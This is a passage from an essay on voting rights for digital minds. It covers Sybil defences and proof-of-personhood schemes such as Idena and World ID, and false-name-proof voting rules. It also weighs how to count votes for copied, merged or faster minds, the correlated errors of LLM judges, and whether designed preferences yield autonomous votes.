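Another defence is to examine the links between accounts. An attacker can create 10,000 accounts and connect them all to one another, but connecting them to real people means deceiving those people one at a time. Systems such as SybilGuard and SybilRank therefore start from accounts they have reason to trust, follow short chains of random links, and give more trust to the accounts that these chains often reach. If only five links lead from the real community to the 10,000 fakes, few chains will reach the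 fakes.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) explains that these methods assume honest users are well connected to one another and have few links to the fakes. It cites work showing that attacks at the edge of a network defeat them, since accounts there have few links anyway. The methods could also mistake a small, isolated community for a cluster of fakes. That may be tolerable when a website is ranking reviews, but in an election it would take votes away from people because they had few online connections.

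The same paper reports a proof that no reputation system can be fully Sybil-proof if it treats all accounts symmetrically. Some systems that judge accounts from one participant's point of view can be fully Sybil-proof. Such systems can help a person decide whom to trust, but an election needs a single roll of voters. Somebody would have to choose the trusted accounts the system starts from, and that person would have great influence over who could vote.

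### Being in one place at a time

Proof of personhood methods try to give each human exactly one account or credential. One of the simplest is the pseudonym party, which the computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed in 2008. Everyone who wants a credential goes to one of several gatherings held at the same time. The organisers give each person one anonymous token, and nobody can collect two because nobody can be in two places at once.

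This comes close to meeting Douceur's conditions, because each person has only one body and everyone is checked at the same time. It also needs no names or biometric records. But it would exclude people who were ill or at work that day, and a dishonest organiser could issue tokens for people who don't exist.

Idena, a blockchain project launched in August 2019, held its gatherings online. Every one to three weeks, all participants had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. In each puzzle, they had to find the order in which some photos told a story. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman found in *Compressed to 0* (2024) that bots failed to create fake accounts during the study period, which ran up to May 2022. They estimated from anecdotal evidence that even an exceptionally quick person could manage only two or three accounts.

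Idena still failed to give each person an independent vote. Passing the test earned people between $2 and $14, and some participants, whom the paper calls puppeteers, began paying others to take it and hand over the secret keys to their accounts. Idena had tried to prevent sales by locking up part of each account's earnings. A seller could withdraw this money after a sale, which would cancel the account the buyer had paid for. The puppeteers got round this by paying people repeatedly instead of buying their accounts outright.

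Twenty-three people or groups controlled at least 40 per cent of Idena's accounts by May 2022, and the three largest controlled about 19 per cent. The findings are more credible because Nikulin, who founded Idena, and Berman both own its tokens and so had a financial reason to play down the failure.

The homeless people whom the Oregon commune bused in could have voted against their hosts in the secrecy of a polling booth. Idena's participants lacked that protection, because whoever held an account's key could vote with it. So even perfect proof that a person is behind each account doesn't show that the person decides how to vote. Idena's puzzles also seem unlikely to keep out today's AI systems.

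### World ID and personhood credentials in 2026

Biometric checks can be harder to fool than puzzles. India's government uses fingerprints and iris scans to give more than a billion residents one identity number each. World, a private company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, aims to do something similar worldwide without learning people's names. A device called the orb photographs people's irises, and they receive a credential called World ID on their phones.

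*Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reported in October that Zoom and several financial firms were adopting World's technology for proving that a user is human. Verified Zoom users can show a blue badge during calls. World has also launched tools for banks that include checks on AI agents (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026). World's app is available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an orb to fully prove they are human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026).

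These customers mainly want to keep out bots and impostors. An election would also require that everyone entitled to vote be able to reach an orb and willing to use it. In its white paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote, the company says that determined attackers may sometimes fool or compromise an orb.

World says it encrypts people's records so that it can't read them and that it keeps no central database of individuals. Regulators have objected mainly to how it obtains consent and what it does with the data. In March 2024, Spain ordered the company to stop collecting data after complaints that it had scanned children and didn't let people withdraw their consent. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning there two months later, after finding that it collected more data than it needed. In January 2025, Brazil banned it from paying people for scans because the money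 might sway their consent. That May, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans.

In December 2024, Bavaria's data protection authority ordered World to let people delete their data in a way that complied with European law, and the company appealed. Deletion is hard to reconcile with a limit of one credential per person, because someone whose iris record was completely erased could enrol again. The system therefore has to keep some information about people who leave.

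Governments could instead issue personhood credentials, which Steven Adler and other researchers proposed in 2024. An issuer would check that each person received only one credential. The holder could prove to a website that they had one without revealing who they were. They would have a different pseudonym on each site, so a site could stop them from opening a second account but couldn't track them by comparing records with other sites. Some of the technical groundwork exists. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites a proposed internet standard from November 2025 for revealing only selected parts of a credential.

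People may sell or lend their credentials, whoever issues them. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the guarantees hold only if people can't do this and automated agents can't generate credentials themselves. Bennett and colleagues argue that proof of personhood protects a vote only if buying enough credentials costs more than winning is worth. If people would sell theirs for $50, a million credentials would cost $50 million, half of what a million copies cost in the earlier example.

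### Rules that extra identities can't exploit

Perhaps organisers could choose a voting rule that makes fake votes useless, instead of trying to detect them. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) identified the rules that treat all options alike and under which nobody ever gains by casting extra votes or by not voting. With two options, the most responsive of these rules chooses an option if every vote is for it, and otherwise flips a coin. All the others sometimes ignore the votes and choose at random.

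To see why, suppose A and B have one vote each. The rule treats the options alike, so each must have a 50 per cent chance of winning. Now suppose A gets a second vote. The rule can't tell whether it came from a second person or from the first supporter using another account. If the extra vote improved A's chances, a lone supporter would have a reason to invent a second identity. If it reduced them, a genuine second supporter would do better not to vote. So A's chance must still be 50 per cent at 2–1, and by the same reasoning at 3–1 and at 100–1.

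Such a rule is useless for almost any real election, since a single dissenter can turn near-unanimity into a coin flip. Wagman and Conitzer's *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008) gives a much better rule for when each extra vote costs something. Let *c* be that cost as a fraction of what winning is worth to a voter. If both options have some support, the leader wins with probability ½ + *c* × its lead in votes, up to a maximum of 1. If *c* is 0.15, a lead of one vote gives it a 65 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of four makes it certain to win. A voter therefore never gains more from an extra vote than it costs. In a large electorate, the lead is usually big enough to make the majority's choice certain to win.

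However, voters can defeat this rule by working together. If A's two supporters in a 2–2 tie each cast an extra vote, A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 per cent, so each of them gains 0.30 and pays only 0.15. This is a serious weakness because parties exist to share costs among people who want the same result. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that resists such groups, but it is nearly as unresponsive as the coin flip. If *c* is 0.1 and each voter has a 60 per cent chance of preferring A, the rule picks the minority's choice at least 40 per cent of the time in very large electorates.

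### Making the status quo harder to overturn

In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2019), Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon avoid Conitzer's result by making it harder to pass a change than to keep the status quo. They accept that some fake voters will get in, and aim only to stop them from forcing through a change that most genuine voters oppose. To pass, a proposal must win more than ½ + *σ*/2 of the votes, where *σ* is the share of voters who are fake.

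If 20 of the 100 accounts in a vote are fake, a proposal needs more than 60 votes to pass. Even if all 20 fakes support it, it needs at least 41 of the 80 genuine voters, a majority. If the fakes all oppose it, it needs 61 of them, or 76 per cent. Once a third of the accounts are fake, the threshold reaches two-thirds, and the fakes can block a proposal that every genuine voter supports. They still can't pass one without a majority of genuine voters.

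This calculation assumes that everybody votes. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) shows that if some genuine voters abstain, a rule can both protect the status quo and let genuine voters change it only if 3 × the fake share + 2 × the abstaining share is below 1. With 10 per cent fakes, fewer than 35 per cent can abstain. The condition is easier to meet if abstainers hold the same mix of views as voters, because their share then counts only once. But in a budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which the paper cites, only 7.5 per cent of about 64,000 eligible people took part. At that turnout, even the easier condition would allow only about 2.5 per cent of accounts to be fake.

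The organisers also have to estimate how many fakes there are. Shahaf and colleagues suggest examining a random sample of accounts, for instance by looking at people's Facebook profiles. AI can now write convincing profiles, so such a check would probably miss many fakes. If the organisers estimated 10 per cent and the true share was 30 per cent, a proposal would need 56 of 100 votes, and the fakes could pass it with the support of 26 of the 70 genuine voters.

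A government could also exaggerate the number of fakes to protect laws it favours, since an official estimate of 30 per cent would raise the threshold to 65 per cent. In a revision procedure, this method therefore reduces the danger of a sudden takeover but makes lock-in more likely.

### When the extra voter is a person

All these defences assume that there is a right number of votes and that fakes push the count above it. If one man runs 50 accounts, officials who discover this can delete 49 of them and nobody loses a vote, because the accounts have no interests or opinions of their own.

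Some proposals extend the same reasoning to AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests giving each human at most one basic credential and tying every AI agent to a human, so that others can see when several agents work for the same person. This is sensible for agents that are only tools. But the emulated woman from the earlier example has no irises to scan and can't attend a gathering in person, so she could take part only as somebody else's agent.

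Proof of personhood also can't show how many digital voters there are. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that these methods use a person's body or social network to establish that they are unique, while anyone can duplicate an AI agent at almost no cost. No current standard can guarantee that AI voters are distinct. The paper suggests that a fingerprint of the underlying model might help, but all copies of one mind could have the same fingerprint.

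Suppose officials find 50 copies of the emulated woman on the electoral roll and can prove they all descend from her. If the copies are conscious and now lead separate lives, removing 49 of them might disenfranchise 49 people. The officials could make the copies share one vote, but proof of their common origin alone wouldn't show that this was fair.

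## How should votes be weighted among minds that can split, merge or run faster?

One person, one vote is easy to apply to humans because each of them stays a single person from birth to death. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined an exception. A surgeon divides his brain and transplants each half into a different body. Two people wake up with Parfit's memories and character, and each believes that he is Parfit. They can't both be him, because they are two people and he was one, and neither has the better claim. Parfit concluded that identity matters much less to survival than we usually assume, but that doesn't settle how many votes the two people should have when only one Parfit was registered.

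Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy of a digital mind might be a new person or only another instance of the old one. Ten copies have a claim to ten votes if they are ten people, but only to one if they are one person running on ten machines. It is easiest to think of them as one person just after the copying, before they have taken different jobs and come to want different things from the government.

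The answer may also depend on what the vote is for. *Does Division Multiply Desert?* (Pummer 2014) asks a parallel question, whether what a killer deserves multiplies when the killer divides into two people. If a country gave people votes as a reward for military service, a soldier's copies should probably share one, since the service happened only once. But if votes protect people against bad government, each copy seems to need its own, because the government could imprison or shut down each one separately.

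Merging makes minds even harder to count. Schwitzgebel's *How robots and monsters might break* (2015) imagines a monster that splits into a million individuals, claims a vote for each, and then merges back into one. He argued that equal rights presuppose individuals whom we can count and who remain distinct over time. There may not even be a definite number of minds. *Group Introspection* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2023) describes 200 robots connected to a central system called Aleph. There are 201 minds if the connections carry only limited signals that each machine has to interpret, but one if the connections are so fast and rich that it hardly matters where thinking happens. In between, neither answer is clearly right. An operator who wanted more votes could slow the connections before registration day and restore them after the election.

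One response is to weight votes by something other than the number of minds. But Schwitzgebel (2026) warns in *Strange Intelligence* that theories that add up benefits have their own problem, because they can justify letting a being harm others if it gains enough from doing so.

### Three minds, one of which makes nine copies

Suppose a town has three digital minds, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each running on one machine at the same speed. Ana loses a vote by 2 to 1. Before the next vote she makes nine copies of herself, so the town has 12 minds.

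The town could give one vote to each mind, or one to each lineage. It could also weight votes by the hardware a mind runs on, how much time it experiences, or how much it differs from other voters. To weight votes by difference, officials could rate the similarity of each pair of voters from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Each mind would get one vote divided by its total similarity to all voters, including itself. Ana, Ben and Cleo have a similarity of 0 to one another.

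| Rule | Ana and her copies | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 83.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| One vote per lineage | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| By hardware, if Ana buys nine more machines | 83.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| By hardware, if all ten share Ana's machine | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| By time experienced, if Cleo runs 1,000 times faster than the rest | 1.0% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| By difference, if the copies are identical | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
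| By difference, if the copies' similarity falls to 0.1 | 72.5% | 13.8% | 13.8% |

### What splitting and merging must not change

With one vote per mind, Ana could copy herself before every election, win by 10 to 2, and merge with her copies the next day. To rule this out, splitting and merging must never change the total weight of the minds involved. If Ana's weight is *w*, she and her first copy must have *w* between them, and if they merge, the merged mind must also have *w*.

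Equal votes fail this requirement because copying turns one vote into two. Any rule that bases a vote's weight only on the mind's characteristics, such as how much it knows or how well it reasons, also fails. A fresh copy has the same characteristics as the original, so the rule must give it the same weight. Ana and the copy then have 2*w* between them, which equals *w* only if *w* is zero.

Weighting by difference meets the requirement at the moment of copying, but not after the copies diverge. Ana's ten identical minds have one vote in total. They have about 5.3 votes when their similarity falls to 0.1, and one again after they merge.

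Voting weight therefore has to depend on something that minds divide when they split and pool when they merge. This could be hardware, or a share of the vote that copies inherit from the original and divide among themselves. Officials also wouldn't need to count minds, because Aleph and its robots would have the same total weight whether they were one mind or 201.

One objection to a rule that never lets copying add votes is that it treats a copy as if it could never become a new person, however long it lives. Human births also add votes, and we accept this because each child is a new person.

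### Votes for hardware

If votes are allocated by hardware, Ana gains no votes by running ten copies of herself on her old machine, each at a tenth of the speed. If she buys nine more machines, she has ten votes in total, whether she runs a copy on each or runs alone on all ten at ten times the speed. The rule therefore gives nobody a reason to make copies for their votes, but it lets people buy votes, as do organisations that give one vote for each token held.

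Weighting votes by hardware would also reward waste. A mind could gain votes by moving to an oversized computer that sat mostly idle, and lose them by adopting more efficient software. Many minds would probably rent their machines, so a company could reduce its tenants' votes by moving them to smaller machines just before an election. Someone would have to decide how much hardware is equivalent to a human brain, and that decision could settle the balance of power between humans and digital minds before anyone voted.

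Stuart Armstrong, who opened the *Ideas wanted* discussion, listed equality and stability among the features people value in an ideal democracy. Such a democracy is stable because powerful groups can usually gain power within the system instead of overthrowing it. Votes for hardware would give up equality altogether but might do quite well on stability, since whoever controlled most of the computers would already be winning elections.

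### Sharing one vote within a lineage

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicated themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* proposed the same rule, starting from the votes people have today. Copies would begin with the original's opinions, so the balance of opinion in the electorate would shift only when somebody changed their mind, not when somebody made copies.

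The simplest version divides the vote equally among the living members of a lineage. A thief could exploit this by stealing Ben's mind, making nine copies and altering them to vote the other way. Ben would keep a tenth of his vote and the thief would control the rest. *The Age of Em* predicts that most emulated minds would fear theft anyway, because thieves could torture or enslave them. The law could require the original's consent before dividing a vote, but the stolen copies would then have no vote.

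Deletion causes a different problem. Hanson expects emulated minds to do most of their work through temporary copies that last one working day. If each copy took half the original's vote and that half disappeared with the copy, a mind that made one copy a day would have less than a thousandth of a vote after ten days. To prevent this, a deleted copy's share would have to return to the surviving members of its lineage. But if members of a lineage disagreed about politics, one side could then gain votes by deleting the other.

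Merging would allow people to sell their votes. Ben could make a copy that carried half his vote and let a rich buyer's mind absorb it. Because merging adds voting weights, the buyer would have one and a half votes. A mind that was about to shut down could also merge with a friend and leave its vote behind, whereas a human's vote ends at death. Officials could give merged minds only one vote, but this would penalise two people who had sincerely decided to become one. A ban on merging between lineages would prevent such people from merging at all.

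All of this depends on reliable records of ancestry. Someone could train a new mind to imitate Ana without copying her, and register it as unrelated. If officials can't tell which voters are copies, they can achieve little by changing the voting rule, as Conitzer's theorem shows.

Even with perfect records, inherited shares would keep voting power tied to the original founders. Suppose Ben never copies himself, while Ana's lineage grows to a million over two centuries. Ben would have as much voting power as the whole lineage, even if many of its members had never met Ana and disagreed with her about everything. In Hanson's scenario, most wages go to copies of about 1,000 original humans. With one vote per lineage, those copies might have only about 1,000 votes between them, while biological humans would have billions.

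Sharing a vote is therefore fairest for recent copies. A society could let each copy's share grow towards a full vote as it lived apart from the others. This would recognise that the copy was becoming a separate person, but the copies' combined voting weight would no longer be fixed. A faction could gain votes by making copies early, waiting for their shares to grow, and merging them after the election.

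### Counting similar voters for less

Officials could ignore ancestry and look only at how alike the voters are. This would also cover minds built to resemble Ana without copying her. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* suggested a variation in which citizens contribute memories to a composite representative instead of electing a leader. The system would remove or merge duplicate memories. Copies would have few experiences of their own to contribute, so making more of them would add little influence.

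Ana could defeat such rules by keeping her politics the same in every copy and varying everything else. She might make one copy love opera and send another to a virtual mountain for a week. In the table, this variety raises her lineage's share from a third to 72.5 per cent. Another commenter warned that any test requiring copies to diverge by some percentage would be too easy to hack.

Measuring only political similarity would be worse, because people would lose voting power by agreeing with each other. If everyone on the same side of a proposal counted as a single voter, every contested vote would end in a tie, even with 99 supporters and one opponent.

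### Four thousand years between elections

*The Age of Em* predicts that emulated minds will typically run at 1,000 times human speed. A four-year parliamentary term would then last 4,000 subjective years for them.

One participant in *Ideas wanted* asked whether a mind running at ten times human speed should have ten times the voting power, since it would experience 40 years under the next government. Shulman and Bostrom support part of this reasoning, arguing that subjective time is the right measure of how much well-being a longer life brings. Anyone who thinks power should be proportional to stakes therefore has a reason to give fast minds more votes. Hanson thinks that one vote per emulation would work badly and that votes could be weighted by speed, though this would require intrusive monitoring.

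If votes were weighted by speed, a million minds running at 1,000 times human speed would have as many votes as a billion people. This would also resemble selling votes, since running faster costs more. Another participant said the rule approximately means "more power to rich people". The questioner replied that money can probably buy political influence more cheaply in other ways. That may be true, but most of those ways still involve persuading voters, who can refuse.

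Officials would have to monitor speeds continuously. If they checked only on election day, minds could rent faster hardware for the day. A fairer measure would be the time each mind had experienced since the last election, but officials would need years of records from private computers to calculate it.

Extra votes may also be the wrong remedy. A five-year prison sentence would last 5,000 subjective years for a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, but it would be better to set sentences in subjective time than to give that mind more votes. Elections could also be scheduled in subjective time, so that fast minds didn't have to wait so long between them. Hanson suggests that cities of emulations might separate into regions for different speeds. Each region could then govern its own affairs and hold elections as often as it needed, which at 1,000 times human speed might mean every day and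 a half. Energy and defence would still require a shared government, and the question of how to weight votes would remain there.

### How many years a voter has left

People already have a version of this argument about whether older people's votes should count for less. *The Voting Rights of Senior Citizens* (Bengtson and Albertsen, 2023) cites a poll taken after Britain voted to leave the European Union, in which a third of voters thought people over 70 should have no say in such decisions. The pollster Peter Kellner calculated in 2018 that the majority for leaving would disappear by January 2019 even if nobody changed their mind, because older voters would die and younger ones would reach voting age.

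Bengtson and Albertsen argue that the all-affected and all-subjected principles both provide a reason to give less weight to the votes of most people over 70, because most decisions will affect or bind them for fewer years. In most versions, neither principle would justify taking their votes away. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argued in 1998 that giving older people's votes less weight might be fair to younger generations.

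Axel Gosseries, in Bowman's volume, is more doubtful. He distinguishes two arguments for giving young people's votes more weight. One is that the young will live longer with the results. The other is that people who die young vote in fewer elections, and heavier votes while they are alive would compensate them. These reasons are incompatible because the first favors voters with longer futures and the second favors those with shorter ones.

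Gosseries thinks the argument from future years is stronger, but he raises serious objections to it. It seems to imply that women should have heavier votes than men of the same age, because women live longer on average. Lighter votes could also damage older people's self-respect at a time when many already feel excluded. And if people's opinions change as they age, today's pensioners may be a better guide to what the young will eventually want than the young themselves.

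Alexandru Volacu and Andrei Poama, by contrast, suggested in 2021 that older people's votes might deserve more weight in some elections, because older people have fewer chances left to reverse the result. Bengtson and Albertsen reply that this ignores the elections in which older people have already voted.

Differences in remaining years are modest among humans, since nobody has much more than a century left. If votes were proportional to remaining years, a digital mind that expected to live for 10,000 years would have as much weight as 250 people with 40 years left. That expectation might depend only on its owner's promise to keep the server running. Temporary copies would have almost no weight, even though the law might determine whether their owners could make their few hours miserable. Lighter votes for the old are also easier to accept because young people can expect to be old one day,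 whereas they can't expect to become minds that live for 10,000 years.

### How much evidence do extra copies add?

Another argument for discounting copies is that their votes may add little information. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are each more likely to be right than wrong and make their mistakes independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. Copies of one mind would tend to make the same mistakes, so adding them should improve reliability much less.

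A formula from statistics shows how much less. Suppose *n* voters each estimate some quantity, their errors are equally variable, and the errors of any two voters have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of a single voter. For *m* independent voters it would be 1/*m* times as large. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voters:

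*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Every voter counts in full if *r* is 0, and all of them together count as one voter if *r* is 1. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 voters count as about 10, and adding more never raises the total above 10. Weighting by difference uses the same formula, with similarity in place of correlation. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that the formula applies directly to raw errors only if the errors are equally variable.

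Recent tests show that language models' errors can be strongly correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and about 94 per cent expected from independent voters with the same individual accuracy. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The effective number of independent voters was roughly twice as high for human annotators.

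Using a wider range of models helps only a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, although together they did better than any single one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

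Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the models that were right were often outvoted.

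Copies of one mind would presumably be more alike than separately trained models. Even at the same-family correlation of 0.53, ten copies would count as about 1.7 independent voters. This is a good reason not to treat a unanimous panel of ten copies as ten expert opinions, or to fill a jury with them.

Shared errors are a much weaker reason to give copies less of a vote in an election. The formula would shrink human electorates too. If human voters' errors had a correlation of 0.1, 50 million of them would count as 10, but nobody would conclude that only 10 people should vote. Shared errors are also hard to measure in politics. Kohli had an answer key, but there is no agreed answer to how much to spend on pensions. Voters may agree because they share a mistake, because they share an interest, or because they are right. People also need votes to protect themselves, not only to pool what they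 know. If a law would shut down ten copies, all ten have a stake in it, even though their opposition may provide little more evidence against it than one copy's would.

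## Does a vote count when the voter's preferences were designed?

Ruth grows up in a strict religious sect that runs its own school. She leaves school at 14, having met almost nobody who doubts the sect's creed, and at 18 she votes for the party the sect's elders support. A rich member of the sect then pays a company to build a digital mind, Seth, that holds the same creed from its first moment. Suppose Seth is conscious and reasons about politics as well as Ruth does. Like Ruth, he wants to vote for the party the elders support.

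People might object that Seth's opinions aren't really his own, or that the man who paid for him has in effect bought a vote. Either worry can arise without the other. If a brain injury changed somebody's politics, we might doubt that the new opinions were hers, although nobody had gained power through them. If a party made a million copies of one independent-minded supporter, every copy might have good reasons for its vote, but the party would still have gained a million votes.

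### Does it matter how a voter came to hold a view?

People are autonomous when they govern themselves by their own values. Some philosophers think that this depends only on a person's present state of mind. Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is our own if we want it to move us and have no reservations about it. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes his claim that for such a person "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt was writing about moral responsibility, but his account has also influenced work on autonomy. Ruth and Seth would both pass his test if they wholeheartedly endorsed the creed.

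The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out a standard objection. Manipulation may have tainted a person's judgments about her desires as much as the desires themselves, and any further judgment used to check those judgments is open to the same doubt. In Seth's case, the company could have installed both the creed and his approval of it, so asking him whether he approves would only check one part of the design against another.

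Others therefore look at how the person acquired the value. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, imagines a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activities only because she was kidnapped and tortured, which she no longer remembers. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, she isn't autonomous in that part of her life. But someone can think her own upbringing was too strict and still accept how she turned out. Christman adds that the person must be able to reflect properly, and that drugs, intimidation or an education that severely limits questioning may prevent this.

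Ruth's case then depends on her school. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Politics of Persons* explains that someone can be autonomous on Christman's account even if she could not reject her basic commitments, so Ruth need not be able to give up the creed. She would fail, though, if her schooling had kept her from thinking about those commitments at all. Seth would pass if he read the contract under which the company built him and was still glad to hold the creed, unless the company had also made him unable to examine the creed critically.

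*History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes Christman's earlier test, which depended on whether the person resisted a desire as it developed, or would have resisted had she paid attention. That version hardly applies to Seth, who didn't exist before he had the creed. The later version does apply to him, but *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) argues that it may be too weak, because only deep alienation from a value counts against that value. A company that can install a creed can probably also install enough contentment to prevent deep alienation.

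### Rewriting a mind and making one

Mele argues that history matters by describing cases in which someone else replaces a person's values. One woman has worked hard to become exceptionally kind. Overnight, manipulators give her a ruthless killer's values without her consent, and the next morning she acts on them. She may endorse what she does, but it seems wrong to hold her responsible for it. Mele thinks it would also be unfair to blame a nice little boy who was given a nastier child's values in his sleep, even though he was too young to be responsible for his old values.

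Seth has lost nothing in this way. He is more like Athena, a being Mele imagines who magically comes into existence with her beliefs and values already in place. If such a being is possible, Mele sees no reason she couldn't hold those values autonomously. His account of autonomy therefore rules out the wrong kind of history but doesn't require a person to have any history at all. But Mele also gives Athena a robust ability to shed any of her values. Seth would be in her position only if he could abandon the creed.

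This suggests that rewriting an existing voter is worse than creating one with the same opinions. If a company changed the values of 10,000 digital citizens the night before an election, officials would have good reason to suspend those citizens' votes until they got their old values back. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a saved earlier state of a mind could review later changes and veto them, but Seth has no earlier state to consult. Mele's cases are also about blame, and we often excuse people from blame without taking away their vote.

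### Learning to want less

People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have. In the 1980s the philosopher Jon Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive preferences, and compared them to the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect so little that they didn't complain about their poor health.

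This is a strong reason not to treat contentment as proof that someone is well off, but a poor reason to take away her vote, which may be one of her few ways to improve her position. Serene Khader, a philosopher who studies women's empowerment, argued in 2011 that people with adaptive preferences don't necessarily lack autonomy. Often the best way to find out what they want is to offer them better options and see whether they accept.

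Some philosophers would go further and say that anyone who embraces an oppressive way of life lacks autonomy, however carefully she chose it. Ruth might then count as lacking autonomy because of what she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that denying a believer's autonomy implies that she has no authentic voice in debates about whether her own religion is right. A free society is supposed to settle such questions through deliberation that includes her.

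A designed mind could want little without having adapted to anything. Suppose a company builds workers who want to work without pay, and they vote against a minimum wage for digital minds. Sen's widows might have asked for more if doctors had offered them better care, but these workers might refuse wages forever, so offering them better options would only show how well the company had designed them. Their votes would also hurt other digital workers who want to be paid.

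### Habermas on designing children

In a 2001 book on genetic engineering, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to parents choosing a child's talents or character. Children can argue with their upbringing and eventually reject it, but they can't argue with a genetic choice their parents made before they were born. Habermas feared that such children would find it harder to see their lives as their own, or to see themselves as the equals of the people who designed them. He accepted genetic treatment for serious diseases, because parents can assume that the child would agree to it.

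Critics reply that a genome picked by chance is no more our own work than one picked by our parents, and that genes leave people's opinions largely open. The second point doesn't apply to Seth, because the company that made him chose his creed. Habermas assumed that a child's design would be irreversible, but Seth's need not be. The company could give him a way to change his values, and the law could protect his right to use it, although he might never want to.

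### What the maker gains

A vote is no less valid because a speech inspired it, so the problem with designing voters must be more than influence. One difference is that design could work more reliably. A campaigner speaks to people who already have opinions and can stop listening, and even devout parents often have children who vote differently from them. A company with precise control over voters' values would rarely fail, and could correct its failures before anyone voted. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, and her company deletes the belief.

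A designed voter has also never held another view. Someone who changes sides after hearing an argument knows the case for her old opinion and may return to it if the argument proves bad. Nobody used an argument to persuade Seth of the creed, so his opponents have none to rebut. Ruth has hardly known another view either, but her elders had to keep persuading her for years, and a friend or a book might have changed her mind in that time.

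Such loyalty weakens elections even if the number of designed voters never grows. If 20 per cent of the electorate will support the government whatever it does, its opponents need 62.5 per cent of everyone else's votes to tie. If the fixed share is 40 per cent, they need 83 per cent. Where constitutional amendments require two-thirds of the votes, a bloc of slightly more than one-third can stop every amendment. Many humans are almost as loyal to a party, but they are usually spread among rival parties, and no one person decided how many of them there would be.

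### A supermajority made to protect humans

Shulman and Bostrom consider using this kind of loyalty to protect humans. They imagine giving 0.01 per cent of resources to humans and the rest to digital minds, which could get much more well-being from the same amount. Digital minds might make the world so rich that humans would find their share at least 90 per cent as good as having everything. The agreement would be hard to maintain once humans are a small minority and slower than digital minds.

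Shulman and Bostrom defend special rights for humans as a practical compromise that reduces conflict and allows for uncertainty about what morality requires. They compare humans in a world populated mostly by digital minds to minorities whom societies already support at some expense, including elderly and disabled people and the British Royal Family. They think the case for these rights would be stronger if the digital minds endorsed them. One approach, they suggest, is to create a supermajority of digital minds that live very well, want to uphold these rights, and would design later generations to uphold them too.

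That endorsement adds very little if the designers produced it. Another company could have built minds that just as sincerely endorsed taking everything from humans.

Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar objection themselves, citing Habermas, and make two replies. The first is that programmers have no natural default, so they have to give a mind some preferences and may as well choose ones with good consequences. The second is that a preference engineered into a human might conflict with her deeper inclinations and leave her guilty or frustrated, but a digital mind could be more unified.

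Programmers must choose something, but they could leave a mind's politics open. The reply about inner conflict answers concerns about the minds' welfare well, but it makes the concern about power worse, because a mind with no conflicting inclinations is less likely ever to change its vote.

Bradley and Saad doubt that engineered consent could justify how a company treats Emma. She can't agree in advance to the process that will produce her agreement. Her consent would also have to be informed, but the company's safety tests depend on deceiving her. Bradley and Saad would demand especially strong evidence that she consents because the treatment mainly benefits others, much as we do when someone offers a kidney to a stranger.

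The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers give it a deep desire to dive into the sun and send back data. It joyfully affirms this desire until it dissolves. One objection is that its makers never gave it a proper chance to reconsider its values. Shulman and Bostrom's digital minds would have much better lives than Sun Probe, but the same objection would apply to them if they couldn't reconsider their support for human privileges.

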